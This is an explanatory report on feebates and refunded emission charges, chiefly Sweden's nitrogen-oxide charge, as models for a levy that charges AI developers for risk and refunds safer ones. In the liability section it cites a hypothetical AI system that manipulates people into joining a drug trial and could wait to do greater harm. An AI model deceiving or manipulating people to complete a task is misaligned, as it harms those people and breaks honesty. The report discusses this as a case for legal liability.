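# Feebates and refunded emission charges as models for AI risk levies with safeguard rebates

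## How a charge with a rebate works

A feebate charges a fee on products or firms that do worse than a set benchmark and gives a rebate to those that do better. In the familiar case of new cars, buyers pay a fee on top of the price if the car has high carbon dioxide emissions and get money off if its emissions are low. Under a refunded emission charge, factories and power plants pay for every unit of pollution they emit, and the money goes back to the same group of plants. France had a feebate on new cars from 2008 until its rebate ended in 2025, and Sweden has run a refunded charge on nitrogen oxides from large boilers since 1992. Both are possible models for an AI risk levy, a proposed charge on AI developers that rises with the risk they impose on others.

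### Harm to outsiders and the corrective tax

A paper mill pays for its wood, fuel and workers, but not for the harm its smoke does to people nearby. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, lists some of the costs to outsiders in such cases: a lower quality of life for a home owner near the smokestack, higher health care bills, and lost business for trades such as tourism. Economists call these side effects externalities. Because the mill does not bear these costs, it makes more paper, and more smoke, than it would if it had to pay them.

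The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account in *The Economics of Welfare*. He describes a person A who, while doing a paid service for a person B, also does good or harm to other people. A cannot charge them for the good, and they cannot get compensation for the harm. Pigou's remedy, which Helbling dates to 1920, was for governments to tax polluters by an amount equal to the cost of the harm to others. This is called a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax.

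Some economists later objected that the parties could settle the matter themselves, a possibility Ronald Coase set out in 1960. A landlord, for example, might pay a polluter to pollute less and recover the money through higher rents. Such deals work in some cases, but they require clear property rights and easy bargaining, and neither side can know much more than the other. Private deals are impractical for most pollution because nobody owns the air over a city and thousands of people breathe it.

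Each firm compares the tax on a unit of pollution with the cost of preventing that unit. Suppose the tax is 10 per unit, and a plant can prevent 20 units with equipment that costs 4 per unit prevented. The plant spends 80 on the equipment and saves 200 in tax. If preventing the next unit would cost 15, the plant emits it and pays the 10 in tax. Every other plant makes the same comparison with its own costs, so the cuts happen where they are cheapest, and the government doesn't need to know in advance where that is.

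### Why firms resist the tax

The plant in this example has bought the equipment for 80, as the tax was meant to make it do. It still emits 60 units and owes 600 in tax on them, so most of what the policy costs the plant is tax on its remaining pollution.

Sterner and Höglund (2000) start from this double burden in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, which sets out the theory of the refunded charge. They argue that the main obstacle to pollution taxes is often the power of the polluters, who can threaten to move away or go out of business. The tax bill also tends to be highest in the first couple of years, before emissions have come down, when firms are also paying for new equipment. A government that expects this opposition may set the tax too low to change anything, or drop the idea.

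A second difficulty is deciding which plants should pay. Measuring emissions continuously may cost more than it is worth at small plants, but taxing only large plants puts them at a disadvantage against small competitors and gives companies a reason to run several small plants instead of one big one. Returning the revenue to the large plants as a group removes most of that disadvantage.

Refunding has a moral drawback that its supporters acknowledge. Under a plain tax, a polluter pays society for using the air. Under a refunded charge, according to Sterner and Höglund, the industry has to clean up to a reasonable level but does not pay for the damage it still does at that level, which departs from the polluter-pays principle. They add that ordinary emission standards also depart from it, since a plant that meets its legal limit pays nothing for its remaining pollution.

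### The feebate and its pivot point

For a product such as a car, the whole scheme fits in one line. ITF's *Feebates*, a 2021 entry in the policy directory of the International Transport Forum, gives it as:

rebate = rate × (pivot point − the car's emissions)

The pivot point is the performance level at which a participant neither pays nor receives money. A car that emits more than the pivot point pays a fee.

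Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feebate has a rate of 50 per gram and a pivot point of 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. A car that emits 150 grams is 30 grams over, so its buyer pays 1,500. A car that emits 100 grams is 20 grams under, so its buyer receives 1,000. Choosing the cleaner car is therefore worth 2,500 to the buyer. If the pivot point drops to 110 grams, the first buyer pays 2,000 and the second receives 500, but the difference between the two cars is still 2,500.

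German and Meszler (2010) conclude in *Best Practices for Feebate Program Design and Implementation* that the rate alone determines the financial gain from choosing a cleaner car over a dirtier one. The pivot point determines who pays a fee and who receives a rebate. A government can therefore make the incentive as strong as it likes without raising any net revenue. However, this separation holds only for the choice between one car and another. A generous pivot point lowers the price of many cars, so some people who would not otherwise have bought a car will buy one.

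The pivot point also determines whether the scheme pays for itself. A scheme is revenue-neutral if it pays out in rebates what it collects in fees, apart from administrative costs. German and Meszler distinguish a feebate from a tax by this balance. In the example, suppose dealers sell two of the dirtier cars for every three of the cleaner ones. The average car then emits 120 grams, which is the original pivot point, and the two fees of 1,500 cover the three rebates of 1,000.

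That balance will not last if the scheme works. Suppose dealers now sell one dirty car for every four clean ones. The fees bring in 1,500 and the rebates cost 4,000. To close the gap, the government has to move the pivot point to the new average, 110 grams. This is why the ITF definition includes frequent adjustment. As cars improve, a scheme that leans towards rebates costs the government more, while one that leans towards fees raises less.

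A feebate is attractive because, unlike a legal standard, it keeps rewarding improvement. A carmaker gains nothing from exceeding a standard, but under a feebate with a straight-line formula, each further gram of emissions cut is worth the same amount, even on the cleanest car on the market. Real schemes have often used steps instead, so a small improvement earns nothing unless it moves the car past the next step.

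### The refunded charge and its formula

A refunded emission charge applies to firms and not to products, and the firms pay it on what they actually emit over a period, usually a year. In the version that Sterner and Höglund analyse, each firm pays a charge *t* on every unit of its emissions. The authority adds up the revenue and returns it to the firms according to how much each of them produced. If a firm emits *e* and produces *q*, and the whole group emits *E* and produces *Q*, then:

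net payment = *t* × *e* − (*t* × *E*) × (*q* / *Q*)

The first term is the firm's charge. The second is the total revenue multiplied by the firm's share of output.

For example, two firms each produce 100 units of output and pay a charge of 10 per unit of emissions. Firm A is the plant described earlier, which still emits 60 units after installing its equipment, and firm B emits 20. Together they pay 800 and produce 200 units of output, so the refund is 4 per unit of output.

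| | Firm A | Firm B | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Emissions | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Charge at 10 per unit emitted | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Refund at 4 per unit produced | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Net result | pays 200 | receives 200 | 0 |

With the rebate, Firm A pays 200 instead of the 600 it would owe under a plain tax. Firm B receives more than it pays, and the treasury keeps none of the revenue.

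There is a pivot point in this scheme as well, though nobody has to choose it. Emission intensity means emissions per unit of output, for example kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. Firm A's intensity is 0.6, firm B's is 0.2, and the average for the group is 0.4. The formula above rearranges to:

net payment = *t* × (*e* / *q* − *E* / *Q*) × *q*

Firm A's net payment is 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) × 100 = 200. Like a feebate, the refunded charge multiplies a fee by the distance from a pivot point. The pivot here is the average, so a firm exactly at the average pays nothing on balance. The result is also multiplied by the quantity produced, which is one for a feebate on a single car.

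In practice, a car feebate and a refunded charge differ in when the pivot point becomes known. The government has to set a car feebate in advance, based on a forecast of what people will buy, and it bears the loss if the forecast is wrong. With a refunded charge, the authority adds up the charges before dividing the money among the firms, so the scheme cannot run a deficit. The firms bear the uncertainty instead, because they know the charge per unit from the start but learn the size of the refund only after every firm has reported its figures.

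If many firms take part, the refund leaves nearly all of the tax's effect on the decision to clean up intact. A firm that prevents one unit of emissions saves the charge of 10 and barely changes the common pot, although in a group as small as two its own refund shrinks noticeably.

A plain tax also reduces pollution by making a polluting product more expensive, so people buy less of it. The refund weakens this effect because each extra unit of output earns a further 4. Firm B pays only 2 in charges per unit, so the scheme is a net subsidy for it to produce more, at least if B treats the refund rate as fixed. Sterner and Höglund think the lost reduction in pollution is minor where the charge is a small part of production costs, demand hardly responds to price, and there are many technical ways to cut emissions. They warn that the loss could be very important for greenhouse gases.

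### Two kinds of refund

The two firms above received an output-based refund, which is divided according to how much each firm produces, regardless of its emissions. The main alternative is a spending-based refund, which helps cover what a firm spends on reducing emissions. In France, for instance, firms could apply for clean-up subsidies funded by an air pollution charge.

Basing refunds on spending instead of output can reverse which firm gains. With the same two firms and the same 800 of revenue, firm A might spend 1,400 on new equipment this year while firm B, already clean, spends 200. The fund can then cover half of the total 1,600. Firm A pays 600 in charges and gets 700 back, while firm B pays 200 and gets 100. The dirtier firm now gains from the fund, though it still has to cover half of its equipment costs. Spending-based refunds therefore help the firms with the most left to do,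 whereas output-based refunds reward firms that are already clean. Refunding spending also requires someone to decide which purchases count as reducing emissions, which is awkward when a new boiler is both cleaner and better in other ways.

Another variant pays firms for the emissions they cut. Heimvik (2020), in *Refunded emission payments scheme*, compares it with the output-based refund in a mathematical model and finds that both can reach a given target, but only payment for cuts does so at the lowest cost. In the model, the charge and the refund add up to the ideal tax. If that tax is 10 per unit and the target is a 40% cut, the charge is 4 per unit emitted and the refund is 6 per unit avoided. A firm that emits one more unit pays 4 and forgoes 6, so it behaves as though it faced the full tax. For every 100 units firms would otherwise have emitted, they pay 4 on each of the 60 they still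 emit and receive 6 for each of the 40 they avoid, so charges and refunds both total 240.

The weakness of paying for avoided emissions is that the authority must know what the firm would have emitted had it done nothing. Heimvik assumes this figure is known and constant, but a real regulator would have to estimate it, and every firm would want the estimate to be high. Norway's industry-run fund combines the two approaches by paying for each kilogram cut, up to a share of what the measure cost. *Intensity-Based Rebating of Emission Pricing Revenues* (Böhringer, Fischer and Rivers, 2022) studies another design, in which rebates give extra rewards for lower emission intensity.

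### What a scheme has to measure

All the arithmetic above rests on a measured harm, a measured output and a pivot point.

The authority must be able to measure each participant's harm on the same scale, such as kilograms emitted from a chimney or grams emitted per kilometre in a vehicle test. If the measurement is wrong, the scheme pays the wrong participants, and firms work on improving the measured figure instead of reducing the harm.

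The rebate is based on measured output because other ways of sharing the money cause problems. If the authority shared the 800 in proportion to emissions, Firm A would pay 600 and get 600 back, so the charge would give it no incentive to cut emissions. If each firm got an equal sum, a company could collect twice by splitting itself in two. Sharing by output avoids both problems, but the participants must have an output in common. Sweden's scheme covers boilers in paper mills, power plants and other sites, and compares them by the useful energy they produce. Sterner and Höglund call this a reasonably neutral yardstick and warn that in other cases a common output "can be hard to define".

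If the pivot point is the group's average, it follows from the other two. Otherwise someone has to choose it, and the choice affects how much every participant pays or receives.

An AI risk levy with rebates would need all of these for companies that build and sell AI models. No meter at a data center can measure the risk that a model poses to outsiders, and much of that risk concerns harm that has not happened yet. There is also no agreed unit, like the megawatt-hour, for how much AI a company has produced. The levy's designers would have to decide what to measure in place of emissions and output.

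## The case for an AI risk levy that pays back safer developers

Supporters of charging AI developers for risk repeat Pigou's complaint about harm to third parties. A developer keeps the profits from a more powerful model, while other people bear most of the harm if it fails badly or someone misuses it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, lists cyberattacks and catastrophic risks among the harms that developers can ignore when deciding what to release.

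No government appears to have enacted a levy that charges developers for risk and pays the money to the safer ones. The American tax proposals that Faivre and Cen list have other aims. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax, paid in company stock, to start a public fund. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would spend contributions from technology firms on workers, infrastructure and environmental measures, though the Tax Foundation points out that Kelly has not specified the tax. Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a trading scheme that rewards efficiency rather than safety. The case for a risk levy with rebates therefore has to combine parts of several proposals.

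### Penalties and rewards in the tax code

The closest proposal to a feebate is *Racing to Safety* (2026), by the law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, who circulated it in 2025 as *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*. They say AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making systems powerful as on making them safe. They blame this gap on incentives, since the labs capture the rewards of more powerful systems while the public carries the gravest risks. They also think ordinary regulation is largely unavailable in the United States, because politicians see it as a handicap in the race with China.

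According to the tax scholar Doron Narotzki's review for TaxProf Blog, the 2025 draft would impose a tax surcharge on companies for preventable risks, such as deploying a system that causes foreseeable harm to critical infrastructure. A company would also have to repay earlier tax benefits if its systems later had a significant safety failure. The government would spend the penalty revenue on independent safety research and better safety benchmarks.

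To reward safety, the draft offers a tax credit for safety research and another for people and businesses that buy AI products meeting recognised safety standards. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives the example of a business choosing between two AI providers, only one of which comes with a 10% tax credit on each token, the small unit of text by which providers bill their customers.

The proposal therefore has a fee for bad performance and a rebate for good performance, but the penalty money goes to researchers and the treasury pays for the credits. Under a levy with rebates, careless developers' fees would instead pay for safer developers' rebates. The proposal also has no pivot point, and a developer that already meets the standards cannot lower its penalties by doing better still.

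The main reason to combine a levy with rebates is political. Arbel now emphasizes rewards because he sees little appetite in Washington for mandates and penalties. But rewards alone need public money and charge careless developers nothing. Sterner and Höglund offered refunds as an answer to the same resistance from polluters. Faivre and Cen add an advantage specific to the United States, where Congress can pass major tax measures with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other laws often need a supermajority.

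The levy could help pay for developers' safety work instead of rewarding them for being safer, much as a spending-based refund helps pay for pollution equipment. Arbel says the most serious objection to such subsidies is that safety work is hard to tell apart from ordinary capability work. He replies that labs already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so they would gain little from elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. This addresses diversion better than it addresses developers relabelling work they would have done anyway. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could claim the subsidy for training it had already planned. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen rely on attestation and audits to catch such claims.

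### Charging for harm after it happens

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, explain why taxing harm after it occurs may not work, though it would spare a government from measuring risk. They model a single developer deciding how many people may use a new AI product. Each extra user adds possible harm to everyone, including the developer. Release is good for society only if the benefit to a user exceeds the total expected harm that user adds across the population. The developer counts only its own share of the harm, so it releases the product too readily.

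In the model, a corrective tax that the government collects once the harm is known works perfectly if the developer and society agree about the risk, but fails if the developer is more optimistic than society, which the three economists treat as the natural assumption.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product would earn its developer 100 million and might cause a disaster costing 10 billion. The regulator puts the chance at 2%, so the expected harm is 200 million and the product should stay off the market. The developer puts the chance at 0.5%, so it expects to pay 50 million in tax and releases the product.

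A developer that agrees with the regulator about an AI system's risk may still release it. If a disaster would cause 10 billion in damage but the company can pay at most 1 billion before it goes bankrupt, a 2% chance of disaster costs it only 20 million on average, because it doesn't count the 9 billion it couldn't pay.

Charging in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of the risk, solves part of the problem. In the model, the regulator can get the final release decision right by not taxing a product it judges beneficial and effectively banning one it judges harmful with a tax equal to its whole price. It is harder to set the right tax on an earlier trial, when a developer tests a risky product on a limited number of users. An optimistic developer tests on too many people because it expects the trial to clear the way for a profitable launch. The right tax depends on how optimistic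 the developer is, which the regulator cannot observe, and developers have reason to feign pessimism because pessimists would owe less. A single rate for everyone would still leave some trials too large and others too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose approval in two stages instead. The regulator first either allows full release or requires a test with a capped number of users. After seeing the results, it either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. In their model, this achieves the best outcome even when developers are optimistic or cannot pay for a disaster. A tax or subsidy could do the same only if it changed abruptly at the right point. Their examples are a subsidy for choosing exactly the right test size and a tax that confiscates the revenue of a developer that departs from it. A levy could apply this idea by refusing a refund to any developer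 that skipped a required test.

The result depends on the assumption that a developer can choose how widely to release a product but cannot spend money on making it safer, although encouraging that spending is the main purpose of a levy with rebates. The paper also assumes that a developer can fully withdraw a product after the test, which is impossible once the developer has published an AI model for anyone to download. The paper makes a good case for leaving the release of dangerous models to an approval process, but it is less useful for judging whether a charge would improve the safeguards on models that the regulator has already approved.

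### Near misses and insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would charge for risk through the courts. Under current American law, a victim usually has to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should instead treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the person responsible pays for the harm however careful they were.

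Bankruptcy limits this kind of liability, just as it limits a tax on harm. To address this, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, can't recruit enough people honestly, and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Nobody intended the deceit, and a more cunning system might have waited for a chance to do far more damage. The court would make the company pay for the injuries and for the risk of the larger disaster.

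Courts can charge developers in full for the risk of a very large catastrophe only if near misses are common. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most 10 billion in one case. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can charge for a catastrophe costing up to 10 trillion by spreading that amount over the 1,000 cases. With 10 near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to 100 billion. Weil accepts that governments may need to approve models before release if near misses turn out to be rare.

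In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, he also explains why he prefers liability to a tax for AI. With climate change, the risk added by one more ton of carbon dioxide is relatively clear, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. He expects that the risk added by any one decision at an AI lab will be hard to see, but that the eventual harm should often be traceable to a particular system and its developer.

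Liability has gaps that a levy might fill. Weil concedes that developers would still spend too little on safety research, because their competitors share the benefits, and that nobody could sue over diffuse harms such as misinformation. An optimistic developer would also expect few near misses, so it would discount the damages just as it discounts a tax on harm. Compulsory insurance would help, since the premium depends on the insurer's view of the risk and is due before anything goes wrong.

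*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) takes that idea furthest. Developers would have to join a government programme that covers disasters too large for private insurers, and pay fees based on the risk they pose. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, it would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Trout would spend the fees on safety research, matching developers' contributions to projects they choose. This is close to a levy with a spending-based refund, although the money supports research that every developer can use.

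American nuclear power is a precedent for the insurance half. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The paper suggests a similar structure for AI catastrophes. Weil objects that the nuclear law also caps a plant owner's liability, which makes sense for compensating victims but weakens the owner's incentive to prevent the largest accidents.

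### What to charge for

The quantity taxed in place of emissions must meet Faivre and Cen's conditions for a corrective tax: the authority must be able to verify it, it must be close to the harm, and the taxpayer must be able to reduce it. For AI developers, there are four main candidates.

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is the easiest basis for a levy to measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was current, favours a tax on training runs that rises faster than their size. He thinks the largest models pose the greatest danger and that a government could track training more easily than use. Such a tax would reward developers for training smaller models but not for adding safeguards. Two developers with equal training runs would pay the same even if only one watched for misuse or protected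 its model from theft. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies would restructure to stay under any size threshold.

One remedy would be to charge developers with a good safety record a lower rate on compute. In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, the blogger quevivasbien gives a reason for caution, based on a mathematical model of competing developers. Each developer buys resources and divides them between safety and performance, and any of them can cause a disaster. Raising the price of resources for the less careful developer often left everyone less safe than raising it for the more careful one. The less careful developer cut back on safety to stay competitive, while the more careful one protected its safety spending. The blogger isn't sure what causes this result, and it reversed in some versions of the model, for example over part of the range when the more careful developer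 was also more productive. The result matters most for discounts on compute. If a charge instead falls whenever a developer adds a safeguard, cutting back on safety raises the developer's bill.

A charge based on evaluation results would more closely reflect what a model can do. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that a firm might pass the test "while changing little about underlying risk". Arbel points out that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a levy based on them could pay developers for building more powerful models. A later section covers whether any safety score is valid enough to base a charge on.

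Reported incidents are evidence of real harm, but that evidence comes late, and the worst incidents may happen without warning. A charge per incident would reward developers for preventing incidents, but also for failing to notice or report them, so the company with the best monitoring might pay the most. The charge would therefore need outside investigators, or a much higher rate for incidents that developers conceal.

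Audited safeguards are the most directly under a developer's control. An auditor can check whether a company monitors use, limits access to dangerous abilities and protects its models from theft. But the charge would reward only the safeguards on the auditor's list, so a new method would earn nothing until it was added. Weil's criticism of best practices also applies here. If nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model safe, a developer can complete the whole list and still produce a dangerous model.

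A levy could combine evaluations with audits. The regulator would give a model points for the harm it could help cause without safeguards, such as a cyberattack, then take points off for safeguards that an auditor has confirmed. A model that starts with 100 points and has safeguards worth a 60% reduction would end with 40. The developer could lower its bill by removing a dangerous ability or by guarding it better. The scheme would work only if someone could justify the 60% figure.

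### How to share out the refund

The levy also needs a measure of output. Suppose two developers each have 40 risk points and the charge is 10 million per point. Each pays 400 million, so the pot is 800 million. Developer A sells expensive tools to businesses and has 75% of the two developers' combined revenue but only 20% of their combined usage. Developer B runs a cheap chatbot for the public. The two use equal amounts of compute.

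| Refund shared by | A receives | B receives | A's net result | B's net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 600 million | 200 million | gains 200 million | pays 200 million |
| Usage | 160 million | 640 million | pays 240 million | gains 240 million |
| Compute | 400 million | 400 million | 0 | 0 |

The regulator rates the two developers as equally safe, yet A's result varies by 440 million depending on which measure of output is used. Boilers avoid this problem because their emissions grow with the energy they produce. The levy could work the same way if each developer's points were multiplied by its output before charging. Equally rated developers would then break even under any measure of output. But this assumes that risk grows in proportion to sales or use, and a model with few customers can still do great damage if someone steals it.

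Basing the refund on revenue has the advantage that companies already keep audited accounts. But it rewards developers for charging more and selling more, and gives nothing to a developer that releases its model for free. Large technology companies would also have to separate their AI income from their other income, which Faivre and Cen consider difficult.

Basing refunds on usage, which the authority could count in tokens, favours developers with many users and low prices. It also rewards padding, because a developer whose model gives answers twice as long earns twice the refund. If the refund per token exceeded the cost of producing one, a developer could profit by having its models generate text for each other. Once people download a model and run it on their own machines, its developer can no longer count the tokens.

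Compute is harder to inflate because it costs money, but a refund based on it would pay developers to use more of the resource that the most powerful models depend on. Such a refund also would not work with a flat charge on compute, because each developer would get back exactly what it had paid.

### Objections to the levy as a whole

Faivre and Cen report the concern that companies will treat a tax as a licence to keep doing harm, which is most serious where money cannot undo the harm. They answer that taxes should accompany other rules, not replace them. This suggests that a levy with rebates should apply only to models that pass the approval process of Guerreiro and colleagues. Otherwise a developer could buy the right to release a model that no responsible regulator would allow.

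Developers might also move abroad. Arbel's credit for buyers avoids much of this problem because it depends on where the customer is, so a foreign company has the same reason as an American one to seek certification. A levy on models sold in a country, wherever they were trained, would likewise apply to foreign developers. The refund would also weaken the incentive to leave, since only developers with above-average risk would lose money by staying.

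The lobbying objection is harder to answer. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel turn to taxes partly because companies can capture ordinary regulation, but Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies that lobby more also pay lower effective tax rates. With refunds, a looser safeguard test or a different measure of output would move money from one developer to another, so rivals would have reason to oppose each other's requests. They could still join forces to keep the charge per point low.

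The last objection is that tax officials lack the expertise and agreed metrics to judge AI safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel reply, in Narotzki's account, that waiting for perfect measures only favours spending on capability, and that governments should begin with broad, verifiable categories and refine them later. That is a reasonable way to begin a subsidy, where a mistake mostly wastes public money, but under a refunded levy a mistake in the ratings would make a safer developer pay its less safe competitor.

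## The case for full refunds: Sweden's nitrogen-oxide charge

Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides has moved money from dirtier boilers to cleaner ones every year since 1992. Nitrogen oxides form when fuel burns, and they acidify lakes, over-fertilise water and worsen air quality. The charge is based on measured chimney emissions, so it shows what full refunds can achieve when a regulator can tell good performers from bad ones.

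### Why Sweden gave the money back

The Swedish parliament voted for the charge in 1990, as part of a plan to cut the country's nitrogen oxide emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1995. Regulators had been setting emission limits for individual plants since 1988, but it soon became clear that these would not cut emissions enough. The charge was added to the limits, which still apply.

Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010) explain in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*, a paper for the OECD, that the refund was partly a response to the cost of measurement. The authorities wanted plants to measure their nitrogen-oxide emissions continuously, because these depend on a boiler's temperature, pressure, air supply and shape in ways that are hard to predict. The equipment was too expensive for small plants, so parliament charged only plants that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of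 useful energy a year. The refund helped these plants compete with smaller ones that paid nothing, and it allowed parliament to set a high rate of 40 kronor per kilogram without strong resistance from polluters.

The scheme began with about 200 units, mostly boilers. As measuring became cheaper, Sweden lowered the threshold to 40 GWh in 1996 and 25 GWh in 1997, which raised the number of units to about 400. In 2008 it raised the rate to 50 kronor to make up for inflation, and the rate has stayed there since.

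Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner argue that refunds make high rates politically possible, because polluters protest less against a charge when they get the money back. They compare Sweden with France, which introduced a nitrogen-oxide charge in 1990. The French government worried about its industry's competitiveness and set the rate at about 1% of Sweden's. It also did not require continuous measurement. The French charge had no measured effect on emissions, and the low rate and the lack of monitoring were both important reasons.

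The comparison gives the argument only limited support. France also returned its revenue, through a spending-based refund, so returning the money does not guarantee a high rate. Companies may have accepted Sweden's output-based refund more easily because a plant receives it without having to buy anything, but two countries are too few to rule out other political differences as the explanation.

### The 2024 settlement, step by step

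By 25 January each year, plants report their emissions and useful energy for the previous year to Naturvårdsverket, the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency. The agency checks the reports, adds up the charges and calculates one refund rate for all plants. The agency's annual report on the charge, *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), covers 288 plants with 415 units. In 2024 they emitted 11,453 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and produced 65,217 GWh of useful energy.

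| Step | Million kronor |
| --- | --- |
| Charge on 11,453 tonnes at 50 kronor per kilogram | 573 |
| Plus money left over from 2023 | 20 |
| Minus the agency's administrative costs | 11 |
| Minus a reserve for appeals and corrections | 20 |
| Total to refund | 561 |

(The amounts are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.) Dividing the total by the energy produced gives a refund of 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour (MWh).

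Consider two plants that each produced 100 GWh, or 100,000 MWh, that year. One emitted 0.10 kilograms per MWh and the other 0.30.

| | Cleaner plant | Dirtier plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions | 10,000 kg | 30,000 kg |
| Charge at 50 kronor per kg | 500,000 kronor | 1,500,000 kronor |
| Refund at 8.61 kronor per MWh | 861,000 kronor | 861,000 kronor |
| Net result | gains 361,000 kronor | pays 639,000 kronor |

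A plant broke even in 2024 if it emitted about 0.172 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per MWh. This was slightly below the group average of 0.176 because the agency keeps some money to run the scheme. A plant that produced 100 GWh and emitted at exactly the average rate would have paid about 17,000 kronor after its refund.

The dirtier plant could save 1 million kronor a year in charges by becoming as clean as the other one. Its clean-up would shrink the common pot a little, but a plant of this size would lose only about 1,500 kronor of its refund.

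### Which industries gain and which pay

Power and heating companies sell the energy from their boilers, while a sawmill or a paper mill uses it to make something else.

| Industry | Emissions in 2024 (kg per MWh) | Net result (million kronor) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power and heating | 0.153 | gains 34.7 |
| Waste incineration | 0.147 | gains 16.6 |
| Chemicals | 0.130 | gains 6.3 |
| Food | 0.219 | pays 1.7 |
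| Metals | 0.264 | pays 1.8 |
| Wood products | 0.321 | pays 22.7 |
| Pulp and paper | 0.265 | pays 42.6 |

The three industries that gained overall received about 58 million kronor more than they paid, a tenth of the 573 million that the agency charged. Most of the money therefore went back to the industry that had paid it, though every industry had both plants that gained and plants that lost.

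Only 113 units received money on balance, while 302 paid. This is possible because the average emission rate weights each unit by its energy output, and large units tend to be cleaner. In 2007, according to Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, plants producing at least 50 GWh emitted an average of 0.194 kilograms per MWh, against 0.330 for smaller ones. The most effective cleaning equipment is expensive and can't be bought in small units, so it pays off sooner on a large boiler. Suppose one boiler produces 800 GWh at 0.10 kilograms per MWh and four others produce 50 GWh each at 0.30. The average is 0.14, so the four small boilers pay and the large one receives money.

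Refunds therefore made the losers' bills much smaller, but they did not win support by making most participants better off. The dirtier plant in the example pays 639,000 kronor instead of the 1.5 million it would owe under a plain tax at the same rate. An AI risk levy that shared its refund by usage could also leave most developers paying more than they get back. If the developer with the most users also had the best safety score, all its smaller competitors might end up making net payments to it.

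### How much of the fall in emissions came from the charge

Average emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in the first three years. They went from 0.407 kilograms per MWh in 1992 to 0.205 in 2007, and by 2024 they were about 57% below the 1992 level. The damage to lakes and lungs depends on total emissions, which fell much less. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report that the total stayed at about 15,000 tonnes a year up to 2007, because the scheme took in more plants and energy production rose by 77%.

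Sweden had no comparable group of plants that escaped the charge, so nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused. Two comparisons suggest that the charge helped. By 2004, most plants emitted considerably less than their individual limits allowed, so the limits alone cannot explain the reductions. Naturvårdsverket also compares emissions from burning fuel in industry, which have halved since 1990, with emissions from industrial processes outside the charge, which have fallen by only about 18%. The agency suggests that the lack of a charge on process emissions may explain the difference. This second comparison is rough, because the charge does not cover all industrial combustion and some process emissions may be harder to reduce.

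The most detailed evidence on how plants responded comes from a survey of 114 plants between 1992 and 1996, which Höglund-Isaksson used to estimate how much they spent and how much they cut emissions. About a third of the reduction cost nothing or almost nothing. Plants were already constantly adjusting their boilers to burn fuel efficiently, and once they had continuous readings of nitrogen oxides, they could adjust for those too. They appear to have used up these cheap options before buying expensive equipment. This suggests that the measurements contributed to the reduction, although plants would have had less reason to act on them without the charge.

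The scheme cost society between 25 and 40 kronor per kilogram of emissions avoided. Reducing emissions accounted for half of this cost, monitoring for a fifth, and estimated harm from other pollutants for 23%. These pollutants, such as carbon monoxide and ammonia, can increase when a plant cuts nitrogen oxides. The refund also encouraged plants to produce too much energy, but this added only about 1 krona per kilogram, or 3% of the total. If avoiding a kilogram of emissions is worth at least the 40 kronor that Sweden charged for emitting one, the benefits matched or exceeded the costs.

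Höglund-Isaksson also used the survey to test whether plants made every cut that cost less than the charge. She calculated from the plants' costs how low each industry's emissions should have gone, and compared the result with actual emissions in 1996.

| Industry | Predicted (kg per MWh) | Actual (kg per MWh) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy (55 plants) | 0.300 | 0.289 |
| Pulp and paper (28 plants) | 0.250 | 0.336 |
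| Chemicals and food (24 plants) | 0.100 | 0.235 |

The energy companies cut emissions slightly more than was profitable, perhaps because many were publicly owned and had environmental goals. The other industries passed up cuts that would have saved them money. A boiler is secondary to a paper mill's main business, and managers may have had more pressing problems. The estimates depend on how well the survey captured each plant's costs, but they suggest that even a high charge has less effect on a company that is focused on other things.

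### What refunds do to innovation

Unlike an emission limit, a charge keeps rewarding improvement, so it can also encourage companies to invent cleaner methods. Limits may even discourage invention if regulators base the next limit on the best technology in use, because a plant that adopts something better then risks a stricter limit.

Refunding has its own drawback, which Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner derive from a mathematical model. In the model, one of the charged firms develops a cleaner method and decides how much to invest in it. Under a plain tax, the firm gains from its own lower costs and from any royalties other firms pay to use the method. Under a refunded charge, it still gets both benefits but loses part of its refund when the other firms cut their emissions, because those cuts reduce the total amount refunded.

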